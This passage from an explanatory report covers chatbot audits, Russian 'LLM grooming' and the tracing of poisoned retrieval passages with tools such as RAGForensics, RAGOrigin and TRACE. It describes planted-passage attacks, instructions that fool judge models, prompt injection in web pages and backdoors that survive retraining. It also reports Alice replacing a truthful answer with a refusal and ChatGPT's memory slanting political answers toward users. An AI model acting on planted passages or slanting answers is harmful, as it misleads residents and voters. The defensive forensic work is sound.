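The effect of web access is harder to isolate. A model that can't search has to answer from its training data, which may not cover a recent story, while one that can search may find either the falsehood or the correction. A chatbot can also answer differently through a developer interface than in the public product. Anthropic raised this objection to an audit by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, in which Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to about one in three questions about voting. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers.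 Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), the auditors then compared Claude's answers through the two routes and found them similar. That comparison was internal and covered one model, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of others.

Because so many factors can change, rankings of chatbots don't last. In September 2025, Re:Baltica's *Experiment* found Gemini the least contaminated of five free chatbots and Grok the most. But Gemini did worst in the test by Alyukov and colleagues earlier that year, and it had the highest citation rate in Russian in StratCom's study. Re:Baltica asked only four questions, so its ranking may be largely due to chance.

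### How to run a sound audit

The city could audit its own assistant, or a public chatbot that many residents use, in eight steps:

1. **Fix the list of claims first.** Choose claims before seeing any answers, and include both widely known falsehoods and obscure local ones. Add some true claims that sound unlikely, because an assistant that denied everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
2. **Write a neutral and a leading question for each claim.** Ask both in every language that residents use, and have a fluent speaker check that the translations carry the same assumptions. Report each type of question and each language separately.
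3. **Test the product that people use.** Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had 160 Americans put the same political questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory tilted the answers slightly towards the user's own party. A test through a fresh account would have missed this.
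4. **Repeat every question.** GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Some answers stated as fact that it had, and others found no evidence for it.
5. **Put the same questions to a search engine on the same day.** This baseline shows whether the assistant leaves users better or worse informed than an ordinary search. Decide beforehand what counts as a failed page of results.
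6. **Save everything with its date.** Before the American midterm elections, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, in 78% of its answers to questions that asked for advice on which candidate to choose. About a week after the election it never did, as Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) found. An audit describes the product on the day of the test and needs repeating.
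7. **Have two people score the answers without knowing which system wrote them.** They should record separately whether the answer repeats the claim, whether it warns the reader, which sources it links to and whether it identifies them. They need to read the text as well as the links, because Claude sometimes used web pages in GDI's test without producing citations.
8. **Publish the questions, the rules and all the counts.** Others can then apply their own definition of failure. Give the results for each question separately.

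With a search baseline, the most informative cases are the questions on which only one of the two systems failed. Suppose that on 100 questions the assistant alone fails 4 times and the search engine alone fails 12 times. If these counts are $b$ and $c$, the difference in failure rates and its approximate 95% margin are

$$
\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}
$$

which gives −8 points, plus or minus 7.7. The assistant is probably better than the search engine, but the advantage could be tiny or as large as 16 points. The calculation treats the questions as independent, so a neutral and a leading question about the same claim should not count as two.

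NPR's audit covered 15 stories, too few for a precise comparison, but it included ordinary search as a baseline. Without that baseline, a reader might take a chatbot failure rate of one in four as a reason to go back to search.

### Does grooming work?

People who warn about LLM grooming and people who doubt it often argue about different questions. One is whether propagandists try to influence AI systems, and another is whether flooding the web with articles makes chatbots repeat false claims more often.

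The evidence for intent is fairly good. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation*, leaked documents describe a plan to shape what AI systems will later "know" about the war in Ukraine, its leaders and NATO. This fits the propagandist John Mark Dougan's boast in Moscow about changing "worldwide AI". Neither proves success. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and a plan written to win funding would be exaggerated for the same reason.

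Miller and colleagues also infer intent from how the Foundation to Battle Injustice built its pages. But a standard WordPress plugin adds the setting that lets AI crawlers take unlimited text, and flyingpenguin reports finding the same setting in the code of Demos's own page about the study. The invented sources are stronger evidence of intent, but they could also be meant to fool human readers.

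The best evidence that planted text affects answers comes from data voids, topics on which reliable sources are scarce. In an answer to GDI, Mistral stated as fact that Russia had taken Volnoye, based on a claim by the Russian defence ministry. GDI says this never happened. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, according to NPR. Propagandists could presumably make errors more likely by adding questionable sources.

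Alyukov and colleagues give the best case against the claim that flooding the web worked. If it had, they argue, Pravda links should have appeared in answers to all sorts of questions, but they appeared only when the questions were narrow and closely matched Pravda's stories. The researchers conclude that chatbots use these sites because nothing better is available. They accept that a campaign could deliberately target data voids, but doubt that Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media cover the subject.

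This is a good argument against the idea that Pravda has corrupted chatbots in general. It is a weaker argument against grooming itself, because a data void and a grooming campaign can both contribute to the same bad answer. The campaign may have put the false page online, where the void left it without competition. An attacker would expect to succeed in data voids first, and Pravda's articles can end up filling them whether or not Pravda targets them.

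Neither grooming by the Pravda network nor a shortage of information explains StratCom's results well. Pravda supplied almost none of the citations, and hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented subjects. More likely, a search in Russian returns many pages from Russian institutions, and the assistants treat these as ordinary sources. A subject can also be well covered in Latvian and English while most of the Russian-language material on it comes from Moscow. In that case, Russia benefits from decades of publishing for human readers and has little need to produce material for chatbots.

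None of these audits isolates the effect of a campaign. To do that, researchers would have to compare claims that the network published with similar claims that it did not publish, or ask the same questions with and without the network's pages in the search results. GDI's blocking test comes closest, but with 34 pairs of answers it was too small to detect a modest effect.

The audits provide even less evidence about the training-time path, in which a model learns a claim from its training data. The stories that NPR used were only months old, so the chatbots probably relied on search for most of them. According to flyingpenguin, the Demos researchers never checked whether their models had found the foundation's claims online or learned them in training. Asking the same questions with search switched off would have helped to tell which.

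So far, the evidence supports the doubters' view that the Pravda network has had little measurable effect on most answers. It also supports the other side's view that chatbots often repeat a false claim when no other sources address it. For the city, a rumour about one month's fluoride readings is therefore a greater risk than a large number of articles against fluoridation. Those articles could still affect models that developers train later, which an audit of today's chatbots can't rule out.

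## Tracing a bad answer to its cause and repairing it

The city can learn from an audit how often its assistant goes wrong, but not why it gave a particular answer. Suppose a resident complains that the assistant put last month's fluoride level at 2.1 milligrams per litre, above the legal limit, when the laboratory had measured 0.7. The false figure could have come from the resident's earlier messages, a note in the assistant's memory, a planted letter, a web page, the model's training or a plain mistake. Each cause needs a different repair. If staff guess wrong, they may delete a sound report and leave the planted letter in place.

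### Saving the evidence

Before changing anything, staff should save what went into the answer:

- the whole conversation and the system prompt
- the retrieved passages, in the order in which the model received them
- any stored memory
- copies of the web pages, since a link may lead to different text tomorrow
- the versions and settings of the model and the retriever

Operators also change their products quickly. After NPR told Microsoft which questions its search summaries had failed, those questions no longer produced a summary. Google said it had already updated some of its answers. Anyone trying to reproduce the failures later would have been testing a different system.

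Staff also need the model's answer from before any output filter changed it. The Czech news site Centrum.cz describes a test by the researcher Ihor Samokhodskyi in which Alice, a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex, wrote a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre and then replaced it with a refusal before users could see it. An investigator who saw only the refusal might have concluded that the model didn't know the answer.

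### Changing one thing at a time

With the evidence saved, staff can repeat the question under controlled changes:

1. Ask it again with everything as it was.
2. Ask it in a fresh session with memory switched off, but supply the same passages. If the false figure disappears, restore the conversation and the memory separately.
3. Ask it without retrieval or web search.
4. Restore the passages and remove the suspects one at a time, without letting the retriever fill the gap.
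5. Put each suspect back alone among passages known to be sound.

| Result | Likely cause | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|
| The error returns only with the earlier conversation | The user's input | Did the user paste in text from somewhere else? |
| The error returns only with the memory | A stored note | Who or what created the note? |
| The error disappears when one passage is removed | That passage | Is it a planted falsehood or an honest mistake? |
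| The error remains without retrieval, memory or conversation | Training | Does the model give the same wrong figure each time, or a new one? |
| The error comes and goes with nothing changed | Ordinary error | Have there been enough repeats? |

Running each step once is not enough, because the model chooses its words partly at random. If it gives the false figure half the time whatever it reads, a single repeat will be right half the time, and staff will wrongly credit whatever they had just removed. Running each step ten times is much better. If the false figure appears in eight runs with the letter and one without it, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time.

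The repeats must also start from the saved state, because a correct second answer in the same conversation doesn't mean the cause is gone. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that chatbots usually do better when a user asks them to look at the evidence again.

Removing passages one at a time can miss an attack that uses several. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, four planted passages worked nearly as well as five. Staff should also remove suspect passages in groups, such as everything from one sender.

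In the test without retrieval, a system prompt that restricts the model to the supplied passages may make it decline to answer, which reveals nothing about what it learned in training. Staff have to remove that restriction for the test. The model may then make up a number if it wasn't trained on the city's readings. If the same false figure appears in run after run, that is stronger evidence that the error came from training than if the figure changes each time.

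The same steps work for other bad answers, with a different measure. If the model writes an abusive leaflet, staff check whether the user's request alone produces it. If the leaflet appears only when the model reads a certain web page, that page probably contains a prompt injection. If the model gives a slanted answer about whether fluoridation is worthwhile, staff compare the average lean of repeated answers with the reference answer. The passage that shifts the lean most may be the best evidence in the store, so its influence alone is not a reason to delete it.

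### Finding the passages behind an answer

The assistant's own citations are only a starting point for tracing a bad answer. Research from Washington University in St. Louis, cited by NPR, found that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the sources cited. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) told a model to explain which passages it had used for its wrong answers. Its explanations left out 17% to 33% of the passages planted using the PoisonedRAG method.

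The same researchers built RAGForensics, a tool that works backwards from a reported question and its wrong answer. It retrieves five passages and uses a language model to judge whether each one pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The tool sets aside the passages that do and retrieves more until it has five that don't. In tests with three attacks on three sets of questions, it classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly.

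An operator can then delete the suspected passages and ask the question again. If the wrong answer remains, the researchers conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion is safe only if the tool found every planted passage, and it may not. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by several of the same researchers, tested the tool on attacks that make an assistant refuse to answer. On two sets of questions, the tool missed 54% to 87% of the planted passages because instructions in those passages also misled the judging model. An investigator would have seen the refusals continue and blamed the assistant's model instead of the attack.

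Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's judgment. It ranks the stored passages by similarity to the question, tests them in groups of five, and stops once half the groups tested have failed to produce the wrong answer. If only the first group produces it, the search ends after ten passages. Looking beyond the first five matters because a planted letter in sixth place moves into the top five once someone deletes a letter above it.

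Each passage $u$ in this shortlist then gets a responsibility score:

$$
RS(u)=\frac{\overline{ES}(u)+\overline{SC}(u)+\overline{GC}(u)}{3}
$$

$ES$ is the passage's similarity to the question. $SC$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and $GC$ how well it can predict the wrong answer. The bars mean each measure is rescaled to show how far a passage lies above or below the shortlist's average. A planted letter with values of 1.8, 1.5 and 2.1 scores 1.8. A laboratory report that matches the question but gives a different figure might have values of −0.2, 0.3 and −0.7, and score −0.2. Software then splits the scores into two groups and identifies the passages in the higher group as the cause of the wrong answer.

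Across nine attacks and five sets of questions, RAGOrigin missed fewer than 1% of planted passages and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the others on the shortlist. It took about two seconds per question on a machine with eight graphics cards. The city could use it with a rented model, because a separate open model calculates the scores. But the software always splits the passages into two groups, so it will flag something even when nobody has planted anything, and staff should first establish that retrieval caused the error. A lie and a laboratory's typing mistake can both score high, so staff still need the provenance record to tell them apart.

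Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for influential words and do so before the model answers. Their method, TRACE, measures how much each token in a passage affects the chance that the model begins its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is the token's embedding and $y$ is that opening, the influence is

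$$
I(x_i)=\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_{1:n})\rVert_2
$$

A token's influence is large when a small change to its embedding would greatly change the probability of the answer's opening. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each of five passages, leaving out punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring tokens into phrases. In the balanced setting, a phrase that appears in at least four passages becomes a candidate for the attacker's answer. TRACE then measures which tokens most influence the model to write that phrase, and raises an alarm if the same token stands out in at least three passages.

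On three small open models, with five planted passages per question, this setting detected about 88% of attacks and gave false alarms on 13% of clean questions. In about 81% of attacks, it picked out at least part of the attacker's answer. The researchers also assembled 17 cases in which at least three genuine passages supported the same correct answer. On these, false alarms rose to 39% (20 of 51 tests), because TRACE detects when passages agree on an answer but doesn't check whether that answer is correct.

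If TRACE were used as a routine alarm and one question in 1,000 were under attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. It might be more useful after a complaint. If planted passages caused half of the complaints the city received, about 87% of the alarms would be correct, provided that the other complaints resembled the clean questions in the test. TRACE wouldn't help with the fluoride letter, because one letter can't create agreement among passages, and Chen and colleagues say that attacks with a single planted document are outside the scope they tested. The method also requires the model's parameters, which the city doesn't have.

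### Tracing a claim to training data

If the error remains without retrieval or memory, the model may have learned it in training. The city can't search the developer's training data, but researchers can give an open model the opening of a known article and test whether it recites the rest. DFRLab used this text-completion method in its audit of Common Crawl.

A long exact match is hard to explain by chance. If general knowledge alone gave the model a 50% chance of predicting each token, it would reproduce 50 tokens in a row about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. Stock phrases are much easier to guess, so testers should also try similar articles published after the model's training ended. If the model completes those just as well, it is predicting the text from its style rather than from memory.

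A match doesn't show which website the text came from, since many sites may have carried it. It also doesn't show that the model endorses the text. The Llama model in DFRLab's test also reproduced the phone numbers and web addresses of public-relations firms.

A failed test proves even less, because a model can absorb a claim without memorising any article. Further training can also hide what a chat model has memorised, which is why DFRLab used a base model. The city rents a chat model, so it probably can't show where the model learned a claim, though it can show that the model repeats the claim without outside sources.

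### Repairs that fit the cause

| Cause | Repair |
|---|---|
| Planted passage | Delete every copy, rebuild the index and close the route by which it entered |
| Honest error in a genuine document | Correct the document and keep it |
| Stored note | Delete the note and any others from the same source |
| Unreliable web page | Block or label the source, and supply a better one |
| Jailbreak | Update the filter or safety training, then retest harmless requests |
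| Missed or outdated passage | Fix the ranking, the splitting of documents or the dates |
| Something learned in training | Supply correct evidence, report the error to the developer or change models |

Staff should keep a copy of a deleted letter outside the store as evidence. They should also search the logs for every answer that used the letter, because other residents may have received the same false figure without complaining. The city can then send them a correction, or publish one if it doesn't know who they are.

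After the repair, staff should repeat the original question, several rewordings of it and a set of ordinary questions. Ten correct answers are only weak evidence that the repair worked. By the earlier rule of thumb, an error that appears in none of $n$ runs could still have a true rate of about $3/n$, which is 30% for ten runs and 3% for a hundred.

DFRLab asserts that once harmful content is in a model's parameters, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". It did not test that claim, which is too strong if the aim is to stop a known falsehood from reaching users. For errors that no attack had caused, the RAGForensics study added a correct passage to the store, written so that the system would retrieve it. The answers became more accurate without any change to the model's parameters.

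DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded, in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, that models need curated context, meaning evidence that someone has selected for them. They tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The models did poorly on their own, and reasoning at length hardly helped.

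A developer can also train an existing model further on clean text. This weakened one of the backdoors described earlier, but others have survived it. DFRLab's claim is therefore closer to the truth when nobody knows which corrections to supply, as with a hidden backdoor or a slant spread across thousands of answers. Even then, retraining helps only if the developer first removes the poisoned text, because a new model trained on the same data would probably learn the same backdoor or slant.

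### Fact-checks and cleaner archives

When one operator repairs its assistant, the false page stays online, where other assistants can still retrieve it. A published correction can reach those assistants too. Morgan Wack's working paper linked scarce reliable sources to inaccurate answers. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers also found that once fact-checks enter a model's training data, they may greatly improve its answers.

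A preprint, *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, measured this effect in 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models rejected the fabrication in 81% of answers and repeated it in 3%. The other 16% would have left a reader unable to tell whether the story was true. When at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked the story, models rejected it 93% of the time, compared with 76% for stories that none had checked.

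These percentages imply that fact-checkers had covered only about 18 of the 63 stories, so the 93% rests on few cases. The fact-checked stories may also have differed from the rest in other ways, since fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have spread widely and that they can disprove, and newspapers may have covered those claims too. In an analysis the preprint calls exploratory, models echoed the specific wording of corrections published before their training ended, which supports the idea that the corrections themselves helped. A stronger test would be to publish fact-checks for a random half of a set of obscure claims and compare later models' answers about both halves.

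Publishing a correction doesn't ensure that an assistant will use it. In the PolitiFact study, web search brought only moderate gains even though the fact-checks were online. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, explains that the task was harder than rejecting a fabrication because the models had to choose among six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Corrections also take time, and the German broadcaster DW reports that chatbots are more likely to fail on new, fast-spreading false reports, before they can find a fact-check.

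For bad answers that come from training data, DFRLab recommends auditing shared archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful or low-quality material before developers use it. This would help smaller developers most, since they rely more on public data and are less likely to filter it rigorously. But if an archive deletes pages, its maintainers decide what later models can learn from it, and historians and propaganda researchers lose the material. Labelling the pages instead would let each developer decide whether to use them. Deleting or labelling pages by domain would miss text that has spread to other sites, as most of the Chinese state media text in the study by Waight and colleagues had.

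### Blocking sources or naming them

Blocking a website takes effect quickly and doesn't change the model. NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian Infection* describes a test of safeguards that NewsGuard sells. Leading chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time, while a system with the safeguards repeated none. NewsGuard had presumably already catalogued the claims, so the result is a poor guide to how the safeguards would handle a new rumour. In GDI's smaller blocking test, agreement with the false claim did not fall.

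Blocking also removes legitimate evidence, such as a foreign ministry's own account of its government's position. The city runs the waterworks, so it has an interest in blocking a blog that criticises them, even though the blog may be right. Someone outside the waterworks should keep the blocklist, publish the reason for each entry and hear appeals. Sources should be blocked for conduct, such as imitating a newspaper or inventing sources, and not for their opinions about fluoride.

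An operator that wants to block state media can start from existing lists. NPR checked the links in its test against several databases, compiled by a research centre, a think-tank researcher, two companies and the French government. An operator could require a site to appear on two independent lists before blocking it, which would limit any one compiler's power but let more unreliable sites through.

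A milder remedy is to keep the claim but warn readers where it came from. When NPR's testers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT wrote that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. The warning has to come early, though. Wack told NPR that it's doubtful how much a caveat helps if the reader must first scroll through seven items of disinformation.

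A label works only when the operator knows who runs the site. Labels therefore suit openly state-run outlets better than sites that disguise their owners, which are easier to justify blocking. The assistant could exclude both kinds of site when asked about the fluoride reading, and use the laboratory report instead. If asked whether to fluoridate at all, it could quote the campaigner's blog and say whose it is.

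### Duties and liability in the EU

Few of the duties that European law imposes on operators concern whether an individual answer is true. According to Centrum.cz, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2026. It requires operators to tell users clearly that they are dealing with an AI system and to mark synthetic content in machine-readable form. If the city were in the EU, its assistant would have to identify itself as AI, but this would not correct a false fluoride level.

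The Digital Services Act goes further for online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. If one of these services includes a chatbot, the operator must show that it is reducing the risk that disinformation will harm elections, democratic processes or public health. A city's assistant would be far too small to be covered. The duty also concerns the service's overall risks, so it doesn't determine who must compensate a person misled by one answer.

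Centrum.cz reports that there is no direct legal liability for disinformation spread by AI. That leaves it unclear whether responsibility for the false reading would fall on the city that ran the assistant, the company whose model wrote the answer or the person who sent the letter. The saved passages and provenance record could show what each contributed, but not how a court would divide responsibility.

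Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, has proposed a legal duty for model providers to minimise what she calls careless speech. Providers would have to take steps to align their models with the truth and draw on diverse, representative sources, so that answers didn't depend only on how often a claim appeared in the training data. This would address the advantage propagandists gain by publishing the same story thousands of times. But the aim of truth can conflict with the aim of diversity. For example, one sound laboratory report on whether the city's water exceeds the legal limit should outweigh any number of letters, however diverse their senders.
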